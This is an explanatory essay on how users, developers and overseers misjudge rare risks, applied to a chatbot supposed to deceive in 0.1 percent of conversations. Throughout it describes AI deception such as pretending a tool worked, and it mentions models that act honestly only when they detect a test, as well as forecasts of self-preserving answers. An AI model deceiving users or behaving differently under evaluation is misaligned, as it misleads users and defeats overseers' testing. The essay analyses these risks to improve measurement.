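In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) explain why people underestimate the chance that something happens at least once over many occasions. People often estimate an unknown quantity by starting from a number they have and adjusting it, usually too little, which is called anchoring. Here the obvious starting point is the chance that it happens on a single occasion, which is lower.

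Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested this with gambles. One bet was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, a 50 percent chance. Another was to draw at least one red marble in seven tries, replacing the marble each time, from a bag in which a tenth were red. The second bet wins 52 percent of the time, but most people preferred the first. Most people also preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was nine-tenths red to the 50 percent bet, although it wins only 48 percent of the time. In both cases, their judgments stayed too close to the chance of drawing red on a single try, which was 10 percent in one bag and 90 percent in the other.

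These are two views of the same mistake, and both matter for AI agents that work in many steps. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of deceiving its overseer at each step, independently, and a job takes 200 steps. The job has about an 82 percent chance of being free of deception and about an 18 percent chance of including at least one deception. An overseer who anchors on a single step will overestimate the first chance and underestimate the second. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can be likely to fail even when each component is very unlikely to.

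The marble bets show the direction of the error but little about its size. The options were only two percentage points apart, so a person could choose wrongly after misjudging the chance only slightly. Other research suggests that such errors are widespread. *Understanding Cumulative Risk*, by McCloy and colleagues, gives the example of a 5 percent yearly risk, which becomes more than 22 percent over five years. It cites a 1997 study by Doyle in which only one or two people in a hundred solved such problems correctly.

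People can also overestimate cumulative risk. McCloy and colleagues describe a drug that has a one-in-three chance of causing harm each time a patient takes it. Someone who adds up the chances will conclude that three doses make harm certain, when the true figure is about 70 percent. For rare events, though, adding gives a good estimate. A user who adds 0.1 percent for each of 365 conversations gets 36.5 percent, not far above the correct 31 percent. A user who starts at 0.1 percent and adjusts upwards to 2 percent gets an answer that is too low by a factor of 15.

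We therefore shouldn't assume that everybody underestimates cumulative risk. When De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) asked people about the cumulative risk of floods, one group severely underestimated it and another moderately overestimated it. The underestimators also made riskier choices about insurance. An average would hide this split, as with the insurance bids for a 1 percent chance of loss. Chatbot users may well divide in the same way, in which case publishing the yearly probability would alarm the underestimators and reassure the overestimators.

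Ela (2017) writes that young adults tend to overestimate the chance of pregnancy from one act of unprotected sex and to underestimate the chance from repeated acts. We'd expect this if people adjusted too little for repetition, because their estimates for one occasion and for many would be too close together. A user could make both errors about AI deception by putting the chance at 1 percent in one conversation and 5 percent in a year of daily conversations. If the true rate were 0.1 percent per conversation, the chance over the year would be about 31 percent, so the user's estimate would be ten times too high for one conversation and six times too low for the year. Trying to correct the yearly estimate by making the user more worried about single conversations would worsen the first error.

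Errors in adding up risk over many conversations matter much less to an overseer, who can get the expected count with a calculator. An overseer who has never thought of 100,000 deceptions a day has probably looked only at the rate for one conversation, rather than tried to work out the total and failed. The remedy is to ask about the total, whereas a user who has already asked and guessed badly needs to be told the answer.

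### One conversation or a rule for all of them

Judging a single conversation by its own risk is often correct. A user about to ask a chatbot for a recipe is deciding about one conversation, in which the chance of deception is 0.1 percent. That decision doesn't affect the other 364 conversations this year, so counting their risk would exaggerate what the user could gain by being careful today. Read and colleagues accept that narrower bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions. Slovic and colleagues similarly wrote that motorists, who consider one trip, and safety officials, who consider a whole population of trips, each believe "with some justice" that their own analysis is right.

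A precaution that isn't worthwhile for one conversation doesn't become worthwhile over a year of them. Suppose it takes a minute to check a chatbot's answer, and an undetected deception wastes two hours. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a check saves about seven seconds on average, so it isn't worth making. Over a year of daily conversations, the user would spend about six hours on checks to save about 44 minutes. If a deception would waste 50 hours, a check saves three minutes on average and is worthwhile, again over one conversation or 365. Someone who multiplies correctly gets the same answer whether they consider one conversation or the whole year. Considering one at a time is a problem for people who treat 0.1 percent as zero, since they will skip the worthwhile check along with the other one.

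But many of the decisions that matter cover more than one conversation. A developer who releases a model, or leaves a known fault in it, makes one choice that applies to every later conversation. An engineer who reads a transcript in which the chatbot pretended to open a web page may reasonably grade that one incident as minor. If the engineer closes the case because of that grade, and colleagues do the same with the next thousand transcripts, they will have accepted the behaviour everywhere without anyone deciding whether the total amount of deception was acceptable.

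Users have policies too, in the form of habits. Few people decide in each conversation whether to check what a chatbot tells them, just as few drivers decide on each trip whether to wear a seat belt. An employer that sets a rule for its staff has even less reason to consider conversations one at a time.

Suppose a law firm has 200 lawyers, who each have ten conversations with the chatbot on each of 250 working days. That makes 500,000 conversations a year and, at a rate of 0.1 percent, about 500 deceptions. We also suppose that one conversation in 50 is used for a court filing, where a deception wastes 50 hours, that a deception anywhere else wastes two hours, that deceptions are equally common in both kinds of work, and that a one-minute check always catches them.

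| Rule | Hours spent checking per year | Hours saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Check everything | about 8,330 | 1,480 |
| Check only what goes into filings | about 170 | 500 |

The best of these rules is to check only the filings. A partner who thinks "it hardly ever happens" will check nothing and miss a net saving of about 330 hours a year. A partner alarmed by the figure of 500 deceptions may order checks on everything, which would take nearly 7,000 hours more than it saved. The firm has to consider all its conversations together and then ask how they differ to find the best rule.

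## Generalising from the conversations one has seen

The partner who thinks "it hardly ever happens" may think so only because they have used the chatbot for months without catching it in a lie, and they may never have looked up a deception rate. Most people probably form their opinion of a chatbot this way, including people at the company that makes it.

Suppose a chatbot deceives in 0.1 percent of its conversations. If the conversations are independent, a person who has 300 of them has a 74 percent chance of encountering no deception (0.999^300). A chatbot that never deceives would produce the same clean record, so the record does little to show which kind of chatbot the person has been using.

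A person's past conversations are even less informative because successful deception goes unnoticed. If one conversation in 1,000 involves deception and users notice one deception in ten, 97 percent of people will have noticed none after 300 conversations. After 3,000, 95 percent will have encountered at least one deception, but 74 percent will still have noticed none.

A user who does catch a deception will tend to overestimate the rate. One deception in 300 conversations is a rate of 0.33 percent, more than three times the true rate. This is the lowest rate above zero that anyone can observe in 300 conversations, so nobody can observe the true rate in a sample of that size.

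### Reading the odds or sampling them

Psychologists call a choice a decision from description if people have read the odds, and a decision from experience if they have only seen past outcomes. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with vaccination. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Doctors know this figure too, but few have seen such a seizure, so they may give the risk less weight.

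To test this, the researchers gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. These are four of the six choices, with amounts in points:

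| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36 percent | 72 percent |
| 10 percent chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48 percent | 20 percent |
| 2.5 percent chance of winning 32 | 25 percent chance of winning 3 | 64 percent | 12 percent |
| 80 percent chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36 percent | 88 percent |

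The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six choices. People who had sampled acted as though the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted, whether it was a large loss, a large win or, in the last row, winning nothing.

The choice in the first row most closely resembles that of a chatbot user, who can either check an answer, which always takes a little effort, or accept a small chance of a large loss. Of the 25 people who sampled that gamble, 12 saw the loss less often than its probability implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

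Students sampled little, with a median of 15 clicks across both buttons. In seven clicks on one button, an outcome with a 10 percent chance has a nearly even chance of never appearing. Averaged over the six choices, 78 percent of people saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. They also seemed to give more weight to what they had seen last. The average payoffs in the second half of a person's clicks predicted 75 percent of choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. If chatbot users do the same, a deception they caught in January will weigh less in their judgment by June, after a few hundred conversations in which they noticed none.

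### How much is sampling error

Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between gambles, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Students who sampled seemed to give them too little. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, argued that this had little to do with the students' psychology, because many of them had never seen the rare outcome. Someone who clicks eight times on the gamble with a 2.5 percent chance of winning 32 will see only zeros about 82 percent of the time. If that person then turns the gamble down, they haven't underweighted a rare event, because they have seen no sign that the gamble can pay anything.

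Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen. Sixty percent of choices contradicted prospect theory when it was applied to the true probabilities, but 63 percent agreed with it when it was applied to the students' own estimates. Fox and Hadar concluded that sampling error accounted for almost all of the effect.

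That conclusion now looks too strong. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 data sets, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between reading and sampling averaged 9.7 percentage points when they counted how often people chose as though the rare outcome mattered, and 13.4 points when they counted how often choices matched the predictions of prospect theory. Both figures are much smaller than the original 36 points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other certain, but it nearly vanished by the simpler measure when both were risky.

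Small samples were the largest cause. In 36 percent of trials, people chose without having seen every possible outcome. But when experimenters reduced or removed the sampling error, for example by making people click 100 times, a gap of about 15 points remained on average. Some of these methods had side effects, so Wulff and colleagues also examined 3,681 trials in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequency, and the gap persisted there too.

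The dispute hardly matters for a user with 300 conversations, since most such users have encountered no deception and sampling error alone could make them complacent. It matters more for an engineer who has read 100,000 transcripts and seen about 100 deceptions. If Fox and Hadar were right, this engineer would react to deception much as a colleague who had only read the figure of 0.1 percent would. The meta-analysis suggests that the engineer would react less strongly. That weaker reaction could be closer to the right one, because people who read odds tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

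These experiments counted an outcome as rare if its chance was 20 percent or less, and the rarest outcome in the original study had a 2.5 percent chance, 25 times the chatbot's deception rate. In choices between a risky and a certain option, the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer, so the effect might be larger at 0.1 percent, but that is an extrapolation. Chatbot users can also have a published rate besides their own experience, and in the flood-insurance experiments the effect of the 30-year figure persisted through a run of uneventful rounds.

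The chatbot user also gets less reliable feedback than the student did. Each click showed the student what had happened, so more clicks would have brought their estimate closer to the true odds. A user who notices only one deception in ten will observe a rate that settles near 0.01 percent, a tenth of the true rate, however many conversations they have.

### A clean test of 1,000 conversations

Developers can examine conversations much more carefully than users can, but they also have to generalise from a limited number. If the true rate of deception is 0.1 percent, a developer who runs 1,000 test conversations has a 37 percent chance of finding no deception.

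Surgeons met this problem when they began to report series of keyhole operations without a serious complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had published in 1983, known as the rule of three. The rule finds the rate p at which the chance of n clean trials in a row would be only 5 percent:

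(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule of three to published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the rate of these outcomes ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. At any rate above its limit, a series would have included at least one case more than 95 percent of the time.

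For the developer, the upper limit on the deception rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. At 100 million conversations a day, that would allow up to 300,000 deceptions daily. To lower the limit to 3,000 a day, the developer would need 100,000 conversations with no deception, and to lower it to 30 a day, the developer would need 10 million.

However, 300,000 is a limit, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, and it would be odd to ignore this. If we initially expect the new rate to be about the same as the old one, and think it 95 percent likely to be below 0.75 percent,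 the 167 patients without a serious reaction lower our best estimate to 0.022 percent.

A developer can use the previous model's record in the same way. Suppose that record is as informative as seeing the new model deceive once in 1,000 conversations. Adding 1,000 conversations without deception lowers the rate to one in 2,000, so the best estimate is 50,000 deceptions a day across 100 million conversations. A developer who assumes there will be none is ignoring the previous model's record. The figure of 300,000 is the worst plausible case, and a critic who presents it as the likely one overstates the risk.

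A pessimistic estimate of a test's error rate can make people less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. By the rule of three, the test's false-alarm rate could have been as high as 3/13,000, which would give her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. A best estimate of the false-alarm rate put the chance at 5.3 percent. Similarly, if a monitor for a rare kind of AI deception has checked 13,000 honest conversations without a false alarm, an overseer who assumes the worst about its reliability will be too quick to dismiss its first alert.

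How much a clean test shows also depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a safety test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. If the model passes every prompt, the odds that it misbehaves on 0.5 percent of prompts rather than 1 percent rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it misbehaves on 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent rise by a factor of only 1.3. For this lower pair of rates, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

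So clean tests of this size are good evidence that deception isn't common, but they can hardly rule out the rates that people call negligible. These calculations also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones and are roughly independent. Kaur notes that models can behave differently when they detect a test. A model that is honest only when it recognises a test could pass 10 million test conversations and still deceive users.

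Testers also often run few trials on each prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three attempts. A prompt that fails one time in ten produces no failure in three attempts 73 percent of the time, so some of these pairs were probably unsafe. Failures were concentrated in a small set of prompts, several of which failed all three times, so a tester who happened to leave out those prompts would have been reassured.

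### Forecasting from near misses

A developer can get more out of a clean test by measuring how close each conversation came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on another attempt. The method works as follows:

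1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many answers, or calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of queries that score higher. Among the riskiest queries, log S tends to fall along a straight line as ψ rises, so fit a line, log S = aψ + b.
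4. For a deployment of n queries, extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that one query in n exceeds. Convert this score back into a probability.

An invented example shows what the straight line implies. In a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 percent each have at least a one in 10^8 chance of a harmful answer, and the single riskiest has a one in 10^4 chance. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 between the riskiest query in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000. If the line holds, the exponent halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A deployment of 100,000 queries should therefore contain one that draws a harmful answer one time in ten. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers.

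Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a model to write 100,000 queries for each. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 percent across all combinations of test and deployment size. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

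They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, given various instructions about its role, with an average error of 5 percentage points. They did not test deception, which would be harder to forecast. A lie can be worded in countless ways, so testers would have to sample many answers to each query and judge whether each one was deceptive. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers to queries about dangerous substances and forecast whether the riskiest query would be more likely than not to produce useful instructions. Those forecasts were right 75 percent of the time.

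The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting a day's 100 million conversations from 1,000 test conversations extends the line by a factor of 100,000. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can come out too low when a rare kind of query is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the ordinary queries. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

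Developers can avoid some of this by taking test conversations from real traffic, as OpenAI did to forecast lying about tools. They can also make rare failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model to produce harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a hundredth of a case. This gives the risk for a particular query but does not show which queries users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures could itself be dangerous, even in a test.

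### When people see the error

The argument so far seems to imply that people will trust AI systems too much. But older research, which began with simple forecasting algorithms, found that people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake, and judged it more harshly than they judged a human adviser. Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in 2015. Other researchers have found the opposite, with people preferring an algorithm's judgment to a human's or accepting its output uncritically.

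For generative AI, the evidence of a harsh reaction is weaker. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool making ten diagrams, with one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them 50 cents each time it drew the right diagram. The last column below gives what a turn would have been worth if the tool had kept the success rate they had just seen.

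| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Value of a turn at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, but four extra errors lowered the average bid by only 6 cents, while they lowered the value of a turn by 20 cents. The low bids after one error fit the idea that the first error causes most of the drop in bids. They could also reflect ordinary caution, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do it well. The experiment had no group that saw a flawless tool, so it can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

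Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lowest error rate in this experiment was 10 percent, a hundred times the chatbot's deception rate, and the errors were failed drawings rather than lies. People might react much more strongly to a lie, for the same reasons that nuclear waste alarmed them more than radon.

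The kind of error an AI makes can affect people's judgement of it more than the number of errors. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, had people audit a simulated AI meant to highlight everyone near a railway track. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants each watched 48 sequences of ten images and scored the AI from 0 to 100. The AI missed nobody in some sequences, while in others it missed people who were hard to make out or people in plain view. Even though a video had told participants that the AI only detected people and could not judge danger, the position of people relative to the tracks affected scores the most across the three experiments, more than how many images contained a mistake.

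The auditors were scoring the possible consequences of the AI's errors as well as how often it was wrong. That makes sense when deciding whether to run the train, but it makes the score a poor guide to the error rate. A user who catches a chatbot lying about a drug dose will probably rate it lower than a user who catches it lying about a film, though both have seen one deception.

Both experiments made the errors easy to see. Anthis and colleagues showed each finished diagram with the sketch it was meant to match, and Müller put the original image beside the highlighted one. A chatbot user rarely has the right answer to compare with the chatbot's. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but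 often unaware of failures that came from choices made before release, such as how the developer had collected its data. The survey did not ask about deception specifically, but a successful lie is also invisible in the output.

### The 97 million and the 3 million

Overtrust and harsh reactions to errors can coexist because they mostly occur in different people. If 100 million users have each had 300 conversations with the chatbot and notice one deception in ten, about 97 million of them will have noticed none and may think it never deceives. The other 3 million will have caught it at least once, and a typical member of this group would estimate that it deceives in one conversation in 300.

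If everyone reported the rate they had observed, the average answer would be 0.01 percent, a tenth of the true figure. For the average to be right, the 3 million would have to overreact and put the rate at around 3.4 percent. Almost nobody would then be accurate, since 97 million people would say zero and the rest would be more than 30 times too high.

On Fox and Hadar's account, people give too much weight to rare outcomes they have seen and none to those they haven't, which would produce something like this division. The meta-analysis is evidence against one part of the account, since people who had seen a rare outcome at its true frequency still gave it less weight than people who had read the odds did. Nobody has tested the whole pattern by following chatbot users over hundreds of conversations and recording both the deceptions they met and the ones they noticed. The claim that unnoticed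 deceptions don't affect trust needs little testing, because people can't react to what they haven't detected. It is still unknown how strongly people react to the first deception they catch, or for how long.

Pooling everyone's experience would solve part of the problem. If 1,000 employees of the developer had 300 conversations each, about 740 would have encountered no deception, and if a manager asked a few colleagues, most of them would probably report none. A record of every case would be more accurate, because the 300,000 conversations should contain about 300 deceptions. But if employees noticed only one deception in ten, the record would list about 30, and the rate would still look ten times too low.

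A developer who judges a chatbot's honesty by complaints can never tell from them alone whether deception has become rarer or harder to notice. Complaints fall by half whether an update makes the chatbot deceive half as often or makes users half as likely to notice its deceptions. To find out which happened, the developer has to take a random sample of conversations and compare what the chatbot told users with the information it had, such as the logs of the tools it used.

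## “99.9 percent honest” and denominator neglect

A developer who has measured deception in a random sample of conversations could report the result as "deceptive in 0.1 percent of conversations" or "99.9 percent honest." The two phrases seem to report the same measurement, but people may react to them differently. Psychologists use the term "attribute framing" for describing a quantity by either its good side or its bad side.

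In the best-known experiment, reported in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They rated the "lean" beef more favourably, but the difference shrank once they had tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth suggest that people average the label with what they learn from eating, so the label counts for less.

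Chatbot users can average a label with plenty of their own experience, but that experience reveals much less about honesty than tasting beef reveals about fat. Since most deceptions go unnoticed, a typical user would combine "99.9 percent honest" with months of apparently honest conversations, which would reinforce the label instead of weakening it.

The size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of attribute framing on consumers’ attitudes and intentions toward food*, combined 25 articles and found that positive descriptions improved people's attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale but hardly changed their intentions to buy or eat the food (−0.01 points). They also looked for studies of actual behaviour but found none they could use.

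Even the half point is only a rough guide, because the review's definition of framing is broad. Five of the articles compared descriptions such as "lean" and "fat". Many of the others compared a message about a food's advantages with one about its disadvantages, which gives people different facts. If the result carries over to AI, calling a chatbot "99.9 percent honest" would make people think better of it without making them much more likely to use it.

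### What the nines hide

Beef buyers can picture 75 percent and 25 percent about equally well. When a fault is rare, the positive description has a further drawback, which is that large improvements barely show up in it. These are the figures for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

| Described as | Deception rate | Deceptions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent honest | 1 percent | 1,000,000 |
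| 99.9 percent honest | 0.1 percent | 100,000 |
| 99.99 percent honest | 0.01 percent | 10,000 |

Going from the first row to the second prevents 900,000 deceptions a day but raises the honesty figure by less than one percentage point. Server engineers have the same problem with reliability and get around it by counting nines. A service with "two nines" works 99 percent of the time and is down for about 88 hours a year, while one with "three nines" is down for about nine hours. People who don't think in nines will probably read both 99 and 99.9 percent as "nearly always".

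Reyna (2004), in *How People Make Decisions That Involve Risk*, gives a reason to expect this. Her fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store both the exact figure and its rough meaning, or gist, and decide mostly from the gist. She describes a study in which many surgical patients misremembered the exact risks of their options but could still rank the options correctly. She argues that recalling a 2 percent risk of death as zero is a worse mistake than recalling it as 5 percent, even though zero is closer to the true figure, because the patient who recalls zero has missed that the operation could kill them.

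Readers presumably take the same gist from "99 percent honest" and "99.9 percent honest", that the chatbot is honest. A reader who forgets the figure is then like the patient who remembers no risk. "Deceptive in 0.1 percent of conversations" would at least leave the reader with the idea that the chatbot sometimes deceives. This is a prediction from the theory, since Reyna's examples are medical.

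The two descriptions of the chatbot also aren't quite equivalent, unlike the two beef labels. The developer counted the conversations in which a grader found deception. The other 99.9 percent include any deceptions the grader missed, along with all the honest errors. "We found no deception in 99.9 percent of conversations" would be accurate, but it is a weaker claim than "99.9 percent honest".

A high average can also hide the cases people most want to know about. Suppose one of the chatbot's tools fails in 2 percent of conversations, perhaps because a web page won't load. In 5 percent of those conversations the chatbot pretends that the tool worked, and it never deceives anyone otherwise. It is then honest in 99.9 percent of all conversations, but a user who relies on it for research needs to know that it is honest in 95 percent of those where the tool fails.

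The average can improve even if the chatbot doesn't. If it gains another 100 million conversations a day in which no tool fails, its deception rate halves to 0.05 percent, but it still deceives in 100,000 conversations a day. A developer could guard against this by reporting deception as a share of the conversations in which something went wrong.

### 0.15 percent of users, or over a million people

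In October 2025, the public saw the same estimate as both a tiny percentage and a large number of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company called conversations that raise such safety concerns "extremely rare" and did not say how many people they involved.

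OpenAI had said earlier in the month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and journalists calculated that 0.15 percent of them was 1.2 million people. The Guardian and TechCrunch both ran headlines about more than a million people a week.

These figures measure distress among users, not deception or any other fault in the chatbot. Someone who writes to it about suicide may get an excellent answer. The figures are useful here only as a public example of a rate that sounds negligible in one form and alarming in another.

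OpenAI mentioned rarity mainly to explain why its estimates were uncertain, because when cases are so uncommon, small changes in the detection method change the result a lot. It had also worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses, so it would be unfair to treat its wording as a dismissal. Still, a reader who saw only "extremely rare" would be unlikely to guess that the group was as large as the population of a big city. The headlines made it clearer how many people might need help, but less clear how uncertain the estimate was.

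Neither the percentages nor the headlines gave the number of people ChatGPT had answered badly. OpenAI estimated that responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65 percent less often than before, but no one can turn that relative change into a number of people without a starting rate.

Relative figures can be unusually persuasive when a risk is very small. Reyna cites experiments by Stone, Yates and Parker in which people chose between standard and safer products, such as tyres. People would pay more for the safer tyres if they read that these halved the risk of injury than if they read that the risk was 0.0000030 instead of 0.0000060. In Reyna's account, people treated both decimals as "essentially nil", so they saw no added safety to pay for. When the risks were low but less tiny, the two formats were equally persuasive.

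If readers treat 0.1 percent as zero, a developer who cuts deception from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent will therefore get more credit for reporting "half as many deceptions" than for reporting the two rates. Otherwise, the developer will get about the same credit either way.

OpenAI also published test scores for more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its new model met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The improvement seems larger when stated in terms of failures, which fell from 23 percent to 9 percent, a reduction of about three-fifths. OpenAI had chosen hard cases for the test and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

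### People lie too

OpenAI introduced its estimates by observing that emotional distress exists in all human societies, so some ChatGPT conversations are bound to include it. The developer of a deceptive chatbot could similarly defend it by pointing out that people lie too, and far more often than once in 1,000 conversations.

Research on everyday lying supports the second half of that claim. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 students and 70 other adults to keep a diary of their longer social interactions and all their lies for a week, counting any intentional attempt to mislead someone as a lie. The students told about two lies a day and lied in roughly a third of their interactions, while the other adults told about one a day and lied in roughly a fifth. Taken at face value, even the more honest group lied about 200 times as often per interaction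 as a chatbot with a deception rate of 0.1 percent.

These averages also don't show how unevenly lies are distributed. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 adults how many lies they had told in the previous 24 hours. The average was 1.65, which fits the claim that people lie once or twice a day, but 60 percent reported no lies, and about 5 percent told almost half of them.

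The numbers overstate the chatbot's advantage in this comparison. The diary keepers mostly considered their lies minor, and they told many of them to spare someone's feelings or make themselves look better. People use a chatbot more like a reference librarian or a research assistant. A fair comparison would need the rate at which librarians claim to have checked a source they never opened, which the diaries don't provide.

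The counting methods also differ. People reported their own lies, so the totals leave out any they forgot or chose not to admit. A grader counts a chatbot's deceptions, sometimes after reading the model's reasoning, and doesn't have to establish that the chatbot intended to mislead anyone. The human figures would probably be higher if researchers could inspect people this closely.

If the chatbot's 100 million users each told 1.65 lies a day, they would tell 165 million lies in total, so a chatbot that deceived 100,000 people a day would add little to the lies they already tell one another. A common reply to the defence is that no human liar could deceive that many people in a day, which is true but does little to decide whether the defence is right.

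The reply is stronger when it concerns repetition. Different people lie about different things, and someone who suspects one person can ask another. If a chatbot tends to invent a source when people ask about a certain drug, it may mislead thousands of them in the same way. A user who checks by starting a new conversation, or by asking a friend who uses the same chatbot, may get the same invention and take it as confirmation. This matters less if the deceptions are 100,000 unrelated fibs about web pages, which resemble human lies fairly closely, but 100,000 versions of one false claim could mislead a whole profession.

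Repetition also has an advantage, because the developer can prevent many deceptions at once by repairing the model, and nobody can do anything similar about human lying. So the human comparison can help someone decide whether to consult a chatbot or a colleague, provided it covers the right kind of lie. It shouldn't affect a developer's decision about a repair, because how often people lie changes neither the cost of the repair nor the harm it would prevent.

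### Jelly beans and cancer deaths

The headline figure of a million people can also mislead through denominator neglect, which is giving too much weight to a ratio's numerator and too little to its denominator. Many researchers call this ratio bias.

The standard demonstration of denominator neglect comes from Denes-Raj and Epstein in 1994. People could win by drawing a red jelly bean, either from a bowl of 10 beans with one red or from a bowl of 100 with between five and nine red. The small bowl always offered the better chance. *A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012) reports that in studies of this kind, 61 percent of people preferred a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance, and 40 percent preferred a 7-in-100 chance.

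The drop from 61 to 40 percent shows that "neglect" is too strong a word. If people had ignored the total number of beans in each bowl, they would have chosen seven red beans over one almost as often as nine over one. Most seem to have considered the denominator but given it too little weight.

Yamagishi found something similar in 1997 when he asked people to rate the risks of various causes of death, given death rates per 100 or per 10,000. *How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) reports that the ratings were consistently higher with the larger denominator, whatever the true percentage. People rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first.

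Reyna and her colleague Brainerd attribute such mistakes to overlapping classes. The people who die of a disease are also among the people exposed to it, so the numerator of the ratio is part of the denominator. People find it hard to keep such classes apart. They compare the size of the group they care about with the size of the remainder and lose track of the total. Reyna regards this as a bookkeeping error rather than a failure of logic, because people make it even when they know how ratios work.

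One of her examples concerns playgrounds. If 20 children have accidents on slides and five on swings, slides seem more dangerous, but they may be safer if far more children use them. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots. If a small company's chatbot has a million conversations a day and deceives in 1 percent of them, it deceives in 10,000, compared with 100,000 for the large chatbot. A user who compares only the counts will choose the small company's chatbot and be deceived ten times as often. A regulator with one team of inspectors might still be right to send it to the large company first, since most of the deceptions happen there.

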